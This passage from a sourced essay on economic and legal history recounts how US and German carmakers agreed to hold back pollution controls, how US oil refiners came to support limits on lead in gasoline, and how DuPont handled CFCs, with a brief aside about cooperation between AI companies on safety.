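Competition authorities in the United States and Europe have both accused carmakers of agreeing not to outdo one another in cleaning up exhaust fumes. The evidence against them is stronger than the evidence against the cigarette companies. Judge Kessler did not find that those companies had deliberately held back a safer cigarette.

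An agreement like that can block regulation without any lobbying, because officials find it hard to require a device that nobody sells. In 1953 Kenneth Hahn, an elected supervisor of Los Angeles County, asked the county's lawyer whether it could require pollution controls on new cars. According to *Before the Muskie Act*, a chronology on the car history website Ate Up With Motor, the lawyer replied that such a rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on the market. The carmakers were the companies best placed to bring such a device to market.

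Few customers wanted the devices, because a driver who buys one pays the whole cost and gets almost none of the cleaner air. When Hahn went to Detroit, a senior company official asked whether the device would sell more cars. The carmakers still needed an agreement, because the first company to fit a device would show government officials that it could be done, and a rule for everyone might follow. American factories made about 8.6 million passenger cars in 1966, so a rule requiring a $10 part would have added about $86 million a year to their costs.

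### The patent agreement of 1955

By the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, had shown that sunlight turns unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides into smog, and that cars were a main source of both. In December 1953 the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built 99 percent of American cars, trucks and buses, set up a committee on the problem.

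Much of what is known about the committee comes from a memo in which Justice Department staff recommended criminal charges. Representative Phillip Burton of California obtained a copy and published it in the Congressional Record (1971). Prosecutors wrote the memo to persuade their superiors, and the carmakers never got to answer it at trial. But it quotes the companies' own papers at length, and that evidence is difficult to dismiss.

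On 1 July 1955 the carmakers signed an agreement to let one another use their pollution-control patents free of charge. If one company bought a patent from an outsider for more than $300, any other company that wanted to use it had to share the cost. If one negotiated a royalty with an outside inventor, the others could get the same rate. The agreement originally also required each company to send any idea it received from an outsider to the joint committee. The companies dropped that requirement in 1957 because of antitrust worries, though the association kept recommending much the same procedure.

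The agreement weakened the incentive to do research. Companies had to share any solution they found, so they gained little by finding one first and lost little by falling behind. Outside inventors effectively had one customer. A member of the grand jury that later investigated the carmakers suggested to William Scherer, who managed the association's patent department, that an inventor who accepted ten cents a device from one company could not get more from any other. Scherer agreed but pointed out that the inventor would sell many more devices.

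The carmakers also had good reasons to share research. James Zeder, a vice president of Chrysler, argued in 1955 that companies could solve a problem of public interest faster by pooling what they knew. No company could charge its customers for clean air, so competition alone gave them little reason to do the research, and sharing it avoided duplication. In 1967 American Motors switched to a cheaper system that Chrysler had developed, which the agreement made available without royalties. When the federal government later sued the carmakers over the way they had cooperated, TIME reported that the government had encouraged them to work together.

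The trouble came from understandings that the companies left out of the written agreement. In 1957 Ford annoyed its competitors by publicising its work on a catalytic device for cleaning exhaust. In January 1958 the association's engineering committee, made up of the companies' engineering vice presidents, endorsed "a single announcement and a uniform adoption date" for any smog device.

### Three devices

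The simplest device was a valve that sends fuel vapour leaking past the pistons back into the engine. Some military vehicles had used it since before the Second World War to keep out dirt. In 1959 engineers at General Motors realised that it would also cut pollution. The patent agreement did not cover the valve, so General Motors could have acted alone and sold cars with it. Instead, the companies extended the agreement to cover it.

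That November the association announced that its members would voluntarily fit the valve to 1961 models sold in California. One reason, according to an American Motors memo from the same month, was that the announcement might slow down state regulation. But California passed a law on car pollution the following April.

The valve reached the rest of the country later. In January 1961 a committee polled the companies on fitting it nationwide to 1962 models. American Motors and Studebaker-Packard were willing, and a Ford engineer had reported that his company saw no obstacle, but none of the three did so. That June, after a senator had asked the companies to install the valve, the association invited them to list reasons for not doing so. A General Motors engineer commented that the association was looking for problems that would "justify a negative decision". In August the federal health secretary,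 Abraham Ribicoff, threatened to ask for a law unless the companies promised to fit the valve by the 1964 models. In December they promised it for the 1963 models, a year before his deadline, though they could have fitted it to the 1962 models.

California then asked for an improved valve that let no vapour escape, starting with the 1964 models. Chrysler had been preparing to fit it from the start of production but pulled back. A General Motors executive warned the company's divisions that any early change would jeopardise the industry's position with the state. The state insisted, and the companies complied on 1 January 1964, a few months into the model year. Errol Gay, an engineering consultant whom the prosecutors thought friendly to the industry, testified that carmakers could have made the change before 1938.

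Exhaust mattered most because it carried more than half of a car's pollution. By 1962, Chrysler had worked out that it could meet California's limits cheaply by adjusting the fuel mixture and spark timing. When a Du Pont researcher asked a Chrysler engineer in 1961 why the company did not apply for state approval, the engineer replied that the rest of the industry would have "severely chastised" Chrysler.

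In October 1963 Chrysler applied anyway. It began supplying cars with the system to Los Angeles County, and the county decided to buy only Chryslers wherever it could. In February 1964 a Chrysler manager told Ford that Chrysler wanted to cooperate again. Ford's president, Arjay Miller, doubted this and wrote on the report of the conversation that Chrysler was "playing us as suckers". In March the association announced that all its members would aim to meet California's exhaust limits on their 1967 models. Ford's engineers were working to a different date, and a confidential Ford memo that June recommended keeping 1967 as the public goal while the company prepared for 1966.

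### How California ended the delay

The 1960 law required exhaust controls on new cars one year after a state board approved two suitable devices, whoever had made them. This largely solved the problem that the county's lawyer had identified in 1953. The state no longer had to wait for a carmaker to admit that a device worked, and outside companies had a reason to invent one, because approval might create a market of every new car in California.

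In early 1964 the board was testing several devices from outside companies. The secretary of the association's engineering committee advised his superior not to argue with the board about the tests, partly because the inventors might withdraw. They did not withdraw, and on 17 June the board approved three catalytic converters and an afterburner, which burns off leftover fuel in the exhaust, all from companies outside the car industry. Two months later the four carmakers, which had been telling the state that they needed another year, announced that they would fit their own systems to most of their 1966 models sold in California.

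Ralph Nader, the car safety campaigner, concluded in his newspaper column *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…* (about 1973) that the carmakers moved because they might otherwise have had to buy the outsiders' devices. He was writing as their opponent, but the timing supports him. Chrysler also played a part. According to a Du Pont report from July 1964, Ford and General Motors probably could not hold out until 1967 if the state approved Chrysler's system as well.

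In theory, one company leaving such an agreement should badly damage it, and the carmakers clearly feared this. But the others could bring Chrysler back into the agreement because it sold all its cars to the same public and had to work with them on many other matters. They had no such influence over a catalyst maker. Devices from outside companies worked much like independent evidence, except that they showed what was possible instead of what was harmful.

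The method was harder to repeat. No carmaker ever fitted any of the four approved devices to a new car. In 1967 California's health department reported that this had removed much of the carmakers' incentive for further development, because they no longer faced outside competition. The systems they chose did not work very well either, and in state tests of 532 cars from the 1966 model year, more than half exceeded at least one limit.

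### The suit of 1969 and its settlement

A federal grand jury heard evidence for eighteen months but issued no indictment. On 10 January 1969 the Justice Department instead brought a civil suit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and the association. The department accused them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying patents from outsiders, but did not seek damages. The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government wanted.

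After eight months of negotiation, the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a binding order. It ended the patent agreement and prohibited the companies from conspiring to hold back pollution controls, but they admitted no liability. Los Angeles County, New York and other governments tried to stop the settlement because they wanted to sue for damages themselves. Under American antitrust law, plaintiffs can use a trial judgment against a company as evidence in their own suits, but they cannot use a consent decree. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the objectors would have accepted a clause admitting liability, but the companies would not have settled with one. Judge Jesse Curtis approved the decree in October 1969.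 He kept the grand jury's evidence under the Justice Department's control, available to anyone who could show a court good cause for needing it.

Twelve years later the Reagan administration agreed with the companies to relax the decree. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the Justice Department had skipped the public explanation and comment that a 1974 law required. Judge Curtis agreed and cancelled the change in November 1981 (*United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, 1982). The department then followed the procedure, and a year later he approved a looser version of the decree (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Modified Final Judgment*, 1982).

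The new version still barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay a device or to limit one another's decisions about when to install it. It expressly allowed joint research. The companies could again send regulators a joint statement, but could not agree to withhold their own separate statements. They also had to give the Justice Department copies of certain agreements, such as those restricting publicity about research. The order expired after five years, in November 1987.

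### What the plaintiffs conceded in 1973

Meanwhile the states had sued. Fifteen of them went directly to the Supreme Court, where the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) alleged that the carmakers had agreed at least three times to delay pollution controls. The Court declined to hear the case before a lower court had, and the suits went to Manuel Real, a federal trial judge in Los Angeles. The states, cities and private plaintiffs wanted him to make the carmakers fit pollution controls, at their own expense, to cars they had already sold.

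By then the plaintiffs had conceded that their case did not involve proof of any specific delay in developing pollution controls, or of any conspiracy to keep outside companies from making them. They still alleged that carmakers had delayed installing existing controls. For example, they said carmakers could have fitted the improved valve to 1961 models but did not do so nationwide until 1968.

In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, Judge Real (1973) assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay installing pollution controls, without deciding whether they had. He ruled that the plaintiffs still could not have what they asked for, and dismissed 34 cases. Antitrust law exists to restore competition, he reasoned, and smog came from the ordinary sale of polluting cars, on which the companies did compete. If that was a public nuisance, the remedy lay in nuisance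 law.

The concession undercuts the popular claim that the carmakers suppressed clean-car technology for fifteen years, though it does not mean that the agreement was harmless. The plaintiffs may only have wanted to simplify a case about what the companies should do next. The delays that company papers document well are much shorter, at about one model year for the first valve outside California and a few months for the improved version within it. The plan to hold back exhaust controls until 1967 failed.

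It is harder to know how much faster research would have gone without the agreement. The Congressional Record reproduces a 1959 complaint by the scientific director of General Motors that its work on smog was at "a minimal level", and a similar complaint from 1962 by the head of its laboratories. These are good evidence that the company did too little, but the agreement was only one possible reason. Competition was also pushing Ford towards dirtier cars. In 1963 a Ford engineer told an outside inventor's employee that Ford could not afford to control its exhaust if General Motors and Chrysler did not control theirs. During the 1964 model year, Ford took the crankcase valve off many of its cars, except where state law required it.

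So breaking up the agreement could help only if a government also demanded cleaner cars. In 1970 Congress did, setting strict limits for 1975. The American companies no longer had a patent agreement, but they all still told Congress the same thing, that they could not meet the limits. Nader pointed out that two small Japanese companies, Honda and the maker of Mazda, had already met them in government tests.

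### The German carmakers and AdBlue

On 8 July 2021, the European Commission, which enforces competition law in the European Union, fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for a similar agreement. Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, also took part but paid nothing because it had told the Commission about the cartel. Otherwise its fine would have been about €727 million.

The case concerned a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, which turns them into nitrogen and water. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs either a bigger tank, which takes up space and adds weight, or more frequent refills, which drivers dislike. Suppose a car uses 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres to meet the legal limit and is serviced every 15,000 kilometres. A 15-litre tank will last from one service to the next.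 A company that wants to remove 50% more nitrogen oxides needs 22.5 litres. If every company agrees to use 15-litre tanks, none of them has to worry that a competitor will advertise a cleaner car.

The Commission found that between 25 June 2009 and 1 October 2014 the three groups agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should go between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue a car would use. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and they removed one another's doubt about whether a competitor would use it. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, with no agreement on prices or customers, and it cut the fines by 20 percent because the case was new.

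In 2019 the Commission alleged that the companies had coordinated on AdBlue from 2006 and had also agreed to avoid or delay particle filters for petrol cars. Its final decision left out the filters and the earlier years. BMW had set aside about €1.4 billion for a fine but paid €373 million. The Commission also said it had no sufficient indication that the companies had coordinated the illegal software with which Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, a separate scandal that involved some of the same engines.

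The European settlement is stronger evidence than the American one because all three groups admitted taking part and the Commission formally found that they had broken the law. Customers who sue in European courts do not have to prove the violation again. The American case produced neither an admission nor a finding, and the best evidence in it is the companies' papers in the prosecutors' memo.

Even so, the European decision does not establish that the agreement made the air dirtier. When an agreement restricts competition by its nature, the Commission does not have to prove that it had any effect. BMW said the talks had not influenced its products, and Volkswagen said the companies never put the discussions into practice. No court has tested those claims. The decision is therefore strong evidence that three companies can agree to limit a safety technology, but it tells us little about how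 much harm they did.

### Where cooperation becomes a cartel

The German engineers reached their agreement in regular technical meetings, and much of what they discussed there was lawful. The Commission told the companies they had been free to standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and develop a shared platform for the dosing software. A standard filler neck benefits drivers because any pump fits any car. Agreeing on the size of the tank, however, was part of the cartel, and engineers could have discussed it in the same meeting as the filler neck.

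Whether an agreement is allowed depends mostly on whether each company stays free to do more. Companies may usually agree on a minimum that all of them will meet, and they may share research that helps them meet it. They may not agree that none will do better or move first. The relaxed American decree of 1982 followed this principle by allowing joint research but protecting each company's own choice of date. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply it to environmental standards. Companies are safe if the process is open, nobody has to join, members may go beyond the standard and they exchange no more sensitive information than they need. The standard must also not raise prices much, unless the members' market share is small. AI companies that want to work together on safety face the same question.

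An agreement to introduce a device on the same date is harder to judge. Scherer told the grand jury that a uniform date had pushed some carmakers to fit a device before they felt ready. When questioned, he conceded that others might have had a device ready and waited. The agreement on the 1963 models probably had both effects. It brought the valve to every new American car, including those of the slowest company, but it held back American Motors and Studebaker-Packard, which had been willing to fit it a year earlier. A law can set a deadline for the slowest company without stopping others from acting sooner, which is a good reason to prefer a law when one is available.

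Outsiders cannot easily tell the two kinds of meeting apart, so the authorities depend heavily on insiders. European law gives full immunity to the first company that confesses, and later ones can get only a reduced fine. This gives a company a reason to report the others even when its customers and lawyers give it none. Volkswagen cooperated after Daimler and still paid €502 million. The American carmakers of the 1960s had no such offer, and the evidence against them came out only after a grand jury demanded their files.

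On 1 April 2025 the Commission fined fifteen carmakers and their European trade association about €458 million over the recycling of old cars. Mercedes-Benz had again reported the cartel and again paid nothing. From 2002 to 2017 the companies had agreed not to pay the businesses that dismantle scrapped cars, and not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled or how much recycled material went into a new one. Customers who could not compare cars on recycling would put less pressure on any company to do more than the law required. The companies again admitted their part in the cartel and settled.

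Sixteen carmakers kept this up for fifteen years, so an industry can suppress this kind of competition even with more than three or four companies. Their agreement was easier to keep than one on exhaust controls because it mostly required them to stay silent and not spend money. A trade association also organised their meetings, as one had for the American carmakers in the 1950s.

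## Before and after: how oil refiners came to support limits on lead

In the mid-1970s the oil refiners' trade association asked a federal court to strike down limits on lead in gasoline. In 1983 Texaco, Gulf, Sun and Exxon defended stricter limits before the same court. If the number of companies stayed much the same, it cannot explain the change in their position. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, count 268 American refineries in 1973 and 324 in 1981, and within two years the number had returned to about its 1973 level. Refining was never close to concentrated. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the industry's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, at 0.04 on a scale where a monopoly scores 1. That is 400 on the usual scale, where a monopoly scores 10,000.

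Comparing refiners before and after they changed position is not enough, because other things changed between 1973 and 1982. Researchers learned a great deal more about lead, and the country elected a president who had promised to cut regulation. The four companies that supplied refiners with lead additive went through the same changes, so they provide a useful comparison. vLex's copy of a 1984 court opinion, from a competition case between DuPont and the FTC, gives their 1974 market shares as DuPont 38.4 percent, Ethyl 33.5, PPG 16.2 and Nalco 11.8, for an HHI of about 3,000. This concentrated industry opposed the limits in 1973 and still opposed them in 1985, while the unconcentrated refining industry split and part of it changed sides.

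### Catalytic converters and the rules of 1973

The strict exhaust limits that Congress set in 1970 led carmakers to adopt the catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust before it leaves the car. Lead ruins the converter, so General Motors, which no longer owned any of Ethyl, now needed unleaded gasoline for its new cars.

In January 1973 the EPA issued a rule to make sure drivers could buy unleaded gasoline. By July 1974 all but the smallest gas stations had to offer it, and cars with catalytic converters had to have a filler inlet that only an unleaded nozzle would fit. The oil company Amoco challenged the rule in court and lost. The rule alone would have ended leaded gasoline, but slowly, as cars built before 1975 wore out.

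A second rule limited lead in gasoline because lead is poisonous. The EPA proposed the rule in 1972 and was still considering it when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, went to court. On 28 October 1973 the court gave the agency thirty days to decide, and the EPA published the rule on 28 November. Large refiners had to cut the average lead in their gasoline to 1.7 grams a gallon by 1975 and then, in yearly steps, to 0.5 grams by 1979. The final deadline was later postponed to October 1980. Most refiners who commented had wanted the average to cover all their gasoline, both leaded and unleaded. The EPA agreed, so a refiner could comply partly by selling more unleaded fuel.

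### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

All four additive makers and the National Petroleum Refiners Association sued. The law let the EPA control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and the companies argued that this required proof of actual harm from gasoline lead alone. The EPA thought a significant risk of harm was enough, and that it could consider gasoline lead together with the lead people already took in from food and old paint.

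The difference between proving danger and proving harm mattered because nobody can tell where the lead in a person's blood came from. If the EPA had needed to show that gasoline by itself had made someone ill, it could hardly ever have acted. In December 1974 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit sided with the companies, with one dissent. The full court reheard the case and reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so a law about danger lets officials act before anyone is hurt.

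The ruling ended the Kehoe rule, under which critics had to prove harm first. The majority admitted that conclusive proof had been difficult to obtain, and one changed vote would have left the EPA without a rule. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and in 1977 Congress reworded the law to say "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" in order to endorse the decision.

### What happened to people's blood

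The proof came within a few years, largely because the rules were working. Between 1976 and 1980 the Centers for Disease Control, a federal agency, measured lead in the blood of a national sample of Americans. Over those years refiners cut their lead use from 105,000 tons every six months to 50,000. The average level in people's blood fell almost in parallel, from 16 micrograms per decilitre to under 10. Among children under six, the share at or above 30 micrograms, then the official danger level, dropped from 4.65 percent to 2.07 percent.

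The fact that gasoline lead and blood lead fell together proves little by itself, since people also take in lead from food and paint. But the D.C. Circuit's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983) gives other reasons to blame gasoline. Neither food lead nor paint lead had fallen sharply. Blood lead peaked every summer, when people drove most, but exposure from food and paint has no summer peak. Adults swallow very little paint and small babies eat little canned food, yet blood lead fell about as much in both groups as in everyone else. In cities, the soil in front yards, nearer the street, had two to three times as much lead as the soil in back yards.

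The phase-down created a before-and-after comparison that Kehoe's laboratory had never had, and neither the refiners nor the additive makers controlled the measurements.

### The offer to relax the limits

By 1981 large and small refiners faced very different limits on lead. Large refiners had been meeting the limit of 0.5 grams a gallon since October 1980. Congress had given small refiners until October 1982 to comply, and until then a sliding scale let the smallest refineries use 2.65 grams a gallon, more than five times as much. About 60 percent of refineries counted as small. As in Stigler's example of oil import quotas, the smallest refineries got the best terms.

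On 12 August 1981 Vice President George Bush put the lead rules on a list of thirty regulations that the Reagan administration would reconsider. In February 1982 the EPA asked for comments on relaxing the limit, either for everyone or for small refiners only. Additive makers argued that the rules were unnecessary because leaded gasoline was dying out anyway. Nearly the whole refining industry favoured scrapping the rules, according to Newell and Rogers.

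Then some of the larger refiners realized that repeal would put them at a disadvantage. Lead is a cheap way to raise octane, the measure of how well gasoline resists knocking. Without it, a refiner has to buy expensive equipment and use more crude oil for each gallon. If the limits were repealed, companies that had already bought the equipment could not get their money back, while competitors that had put off buying it could keep using lead and undercut them. Alan Loeb writes in *Leading the Charge* that these refiners were more interested in competitive equity than in deregulation.

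In August 1982 the EPA proposed letting small refiners use 2.5 grams of lead in each leaded gallon while large ones kept to 1.1. The agency valued lead at about one cent a gram, so the extra 1.4 grams was worth about 1.4 cents a gallon to a small refiner. That was a large sum in this business, since the whole cost difference between leaded and unleaded gasoline was less than 2 cents a gallon, judging by wholesale prices at the time. The EPA calculated that with this advantage small refiners could account for 34 percent of all gasoline lead by 1990, up from 9 percent in 1982.

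Almost nobody outside the industry wanted the limits relaxed. Of 64 comments from health professionals, 60 opposed relaxing them, and the other four came from doctors sponsored by the Lead Industries Association, a trade group. All 32 state and local governments that commented were also opposed. The EPA reversed itself, and on 29 October 1982 it set a single limit for all refiners, which large refiners had to meet from November and small ones from July 1983.

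The new limit also closed a gap in the old rule, which capped the average across all gasoline and so let refiners put more lead in each leaded gallon as they sold more unleaded. A refiner whose output was half unleaded could put 1 gram in each leaded gallon and still average 0.5. A refiner whose output was three quarters unleaded could put in 2 grams. The 1982 rule allowed 1.1 grams per leaded gallon, however much unleaded a refiner sold. The EPA expected this to cut lead use in 1990 from 38.8 billion grams to 16.2 billion.

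Thirteen small refiners sued the EPA over the new limit. No large refiner joined them, and Texaco, Gulf, Sun and Exxon filed a joint brief supporting the EPA, as did two environmental groups and the publisher of *Consumer Reports*. Exxon, formerly Standard Oil of New Jersey, had once owned half of Ethyl. The court upheld the limit and said the health evidence would have justified banning lead altogether.

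It is unclear how much the large refiners' support mattered. Loeb thinks they were responding to public opinion as well as to their own investments, and the EPA might have kept the limits without them. But an administration that had promised relief to business could hardly claim to be providing that relief when much of the industry no longer wanted it. The large refiners had fought the 1973 rule and lost. The investments it then forced them to make changed their minds, because they now had something to protect.

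### Lead rights

Many small refiners still had no equipment for making high-octane gasoline without lead, so the EPA let refineries trade rights to use lead. A refinery that made 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter received the right to use 110 million grams of lead (Kerr and Maré 1998, *Transaction Costs and Tradable Permit Markets*). It could use the rights or sell them to another refinery without asking the EPA first.

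Suppose two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter. The first has modern equipment and can cut an additional gram of lead for half a cent. The second is old and small, and cutting a gram costs it 2 cents. The first cuts its lead to 80 million grams and sells its unused rights to another 30 million grams at 1 cent per gram.

| | Modern refinery | Old refinery |
|---|---|---|
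| Rights received | 110 million grams | 110 million grams |
| Lead used after the trade | 80 million grams | 140 million grams |
| Cost of using 30 million grams less | Pays $150,000 | Avoids $600,000 |
| Payment for the rights | Receives $300,000 | Pays $300,000 |
| Gain from the trade | $150,000 | $300,000 |

Both refineries are better off, and together they use 220 million grams, the same as if each had met the limit by itself. The trade also gives the modern refinery a second reason to support the limit, since without a limit nobody would pay for rights.

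Real prices were in this range, mostly under 1 cent a gram at first and between 2 and 5 cents later. Between 167 and 345 trades took place each quarter in 1983 and 1984, and on balance rights moved from large refiners to small ones. Kerr and Maré studied 87 refineries that belonged to 30 major oil companies, and found that about two thirds of the rights these refineries bought came from another refinery in the same company. Small refineries with no sister plant were less likely to trade at all. They estimate that the trouble and expense of trading used up 10 to 20 percent of the possible gains.

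Loeb credits the trading scheme with creating a consensus, which seems a little generous. Newell and Rogers report that small refineries still opposed tighter limits in the mid-1980s, and many of the smallest went out of business. Small refiners were better off with trading than they would have been under the same limit without it. Trading probably weakened their case, because they could no longer say that the rule was impossible to meet.

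Checking the trades was harder than the EPA had expected. Service stations discovered that mixing alcohol into leaded gasoline gave them more gallons, and therefore rights to sell. About 300 such blenders were filing reports by the start of 1985, and twice as many a year later, and their reports often contained mistakes. Some traders sold rights based on gasoline that did not exist. Enforcement worked best where the EPA could compare a refiner's reported lead with what the additive makers said they had sold. Refiners misreported their gallons more often than their lead. Having only four suppliers of lead helped here, as people who favour concentrated industries would predict, even though all four opposed the rule.

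### The final limit and the ban

On 4 March 1985, the EPA (1985) announced a limit of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline from July and 0.1 grams from January 1986, a cut of more than 90 percent. Lead use was well above the agency's forecasts, partly because drivers were putting leaded fuel, which was cheaper, into 16 percent of the cars that needed unleaded.

The EPA's economists expected the final limit to cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and to bring benefits of $7.8 billion. About three quarters of the expected benefits came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, an estimate based on fairly new evidence. The other benefits were still about three times the cost. By then most refiners accepted the case for removing lead, though some complained about the timetable. To ease the change, the EPA let refiners save unused lead rights from 1985 for use in the next two years,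 and they saved rights to 10.6 billion grams.

The EPA stopped at 0.1 grams because it feared that some older engines needed a trace of lead to protect their valves. Trading stopped at the end of 1987. Lead became illegal in motor gasoline on 1 January 1996, when almost none was left.

The limits on refiners account for only about 36 percent (over half a million tons) of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded fuel. The newer cars needed it because of the exhaust limits that Congress imposed on carmakers in 1970.

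### Why the additive makers never changed sides

The refiners who backed the 1982 limit and the companies that sold them lead faced the same agency, the same evidence and the same public. The six conditions look like this for each of them in 1982:

| Condition | Large refiners with new equipment | Additive makers |
|---|---|---|
| Can profit from the rule | Yes, through competitors' higher costs and the sale of rights | No |
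| Interests differ within the group | Yes, between those that had invested and those that had not | No, all four would lose sales |
| Product is a small part of revenue | Yes, since they sold gasoline with or without lead | For DuPont at least |
| Independent evidence exists | Yes | Yes |
| Worse law or liability threatens | Not at first, as the government was offering to relax the rule | Not at first |
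| Compliance can be checked | Mostly | Yes |

Refiners and lead additive makers differed most on the first two conditions. Refiners could replace lead mainly with equipment at their own refineries. New processing equipment eventually supplied around two thirds of the octane that lead had provided in the final phase, and other additives supplied the rest. Every gram of lead a refiner stopped using was a lost sale for Ethyl, DuPont, PPG or Nalco, so none of the four had a reason to break with the others.

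DuPont is a difficult case for the third condition. Lead additive was a small part of its business, but it still fought the limits, though within a few years it changed its position on CFCs. Having other products does not seem to be enough when a company can't profit from the rule. Independent evidence was not enough either. In August 1982, after the blood-lead results were public, the Lead Industries Association's director of environmental health still told the *New York Times* that there was "no scientific reason for not relaxing regulations", a remark collected by the Cry Wolf Project. The evidence probably did more to change the EPA's position than any company's.

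Two groups are too few to show which condition matters most. Unlike the refiners, the additive makers could also sell their product elsewhere, a difference that none of the six conditions covers.

### The last producer

Most of the world still used leaded gasoline when the United States gave it up. As other countries followed, the additive makers left the business or merged. Around 1999 the British producer Associated Octel bought a competitor, Oboadler. The FTC charged that the purchase would raise prices in an already highly concentrated market, and settled once Octel agreed to supply Oboadler's American distributor for 15 years, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of The Associated Octel Company Limited*. By 2010 Octel's parent company, by then renamed Innospec, was the only manufacturer of tetraethyl lead in the world.

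In March 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty in Washington to twelve counts, including wire fraud and violations of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bars bribing foreign officials. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations* describes what the company admitted. Between 2000 and 2003 its Swiss subsidiary won five contracts to supply Iraqi refineries under the UN's Oil for Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy essential goods. The subsidiary paid or promised at least $4 million in kickbacks and raised its prices by about 10 percent to cover them. From 2004 to 2008 the company paid or promised Iraqi officials more than $1.5 million to keep the sales going. It also paid officials $150,000 in 2006 to make sure Iraq did not approve a competing product for its refineries.

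Innospec's British subsidiary pleaded guilty in London the same month over bribes to officials at Indonesia's state oil company. The American and British penalties came to $40.2 million. Two of the people responsible, sales and marketing director David Turner and former chief executive Paul Jennings, later pleaded guilty in Britain too. Jennings admitted bribery to falsify product tests, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*.

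Innospec paid or promised about $9.2 million in bribes and made about $60 million in profit on the contracts the bribes secured, according to Stanford's FCPA Clearinghouse, a database of bribery cases. As Olson's formula would suggest, a sole producer had enough reason to pay for the bribes by itself.

With only one producer left, a single export ban could in principle have stopped the trade, but none did. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) worked with the importing countries instead. When it and its partners began their campaign in 2002, 117 countries still used leaded gasoline, and local oil dealers and lead producers resisted the campaign, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded gasoline by 2006. Algeria was the last to stop. In June 2021 its government decided to end sales and expected the state oil company to keep selling until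 December, but stocks ran out in July, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. That was 48 years after the EPA's first limits, and the phase-out covered only road fuel, so tetraethyl lead was still sold for use in gasoline for small aircraft.

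## One company, two products: DuPont, CFCs and PFOA

DuPont and other makers of lead additives were still opposing limits on lead in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator and spray-can chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In the same years it was releasing PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, into the air and water around a plant in West Virginia without telling the plant's neighbours what it knew about the danger. Only a few companies made each product, so the small number of producers cannot by itself explain why DuPont behaved so differently.

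### CFCs before the ozone hole

CFCs, like the lead additive, came from General Motors' laboratories. DuPont sold them as Freon. According to *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann 2018), five companies in four countries dominated world production, and DuPont was the largest.

In 1974, the year two chemists first linked CFCs to ozone loss, DuPont made Irving Shapiro its chairman. He was a lawyer and the first chairman from outside the du Pont family. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, he thought the chemical industry harmed itself by publicly resisting environmental laws. DuPont still resisted regulation of CFCs. It joined other producers in paying $3 million to $5 million for university research, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It also warned that businesses connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed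 more than 200,000 people.

Customers acted before the federal government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and in 1977 the federal government adopted a partial ban. The federal ban came too quickly for DuPont to bring a less harmful replacement to market, and consumers turned to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants.

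European governments did not follow, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market. With their factories partly idle, no American producer could raise its prices much, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade.

In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the controls beyond spray cans and eventually to ban CFCs. The National Academy of Sciences had just predicted that CFCs would destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer. DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of producers and users, to fight the proposal. The Alliance had little fighting to do, because the public had lost interest once CFCs were out of spray cans, the Reagan administration disliked new rules, and by 1983 the Academy had cut its forecast to between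 2 and 4 percent.

DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes, on which it had spent about $70 million in the late 1970s, according to Falkner. Its chemists had found several, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, who later became chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" while CFCs were on sale.

Shapiro's approach did show in DuPont's position on broader laws. In 1976 he had Heckert work with Congress and the EPA to draft the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals. In 1980 DuPont broke with the chemical industry's trade association to back a version of the Superfund law, which makes companies pay to clean up old waste sites. Both laws later affected what happened with PFOA.

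### The change of position in 1986

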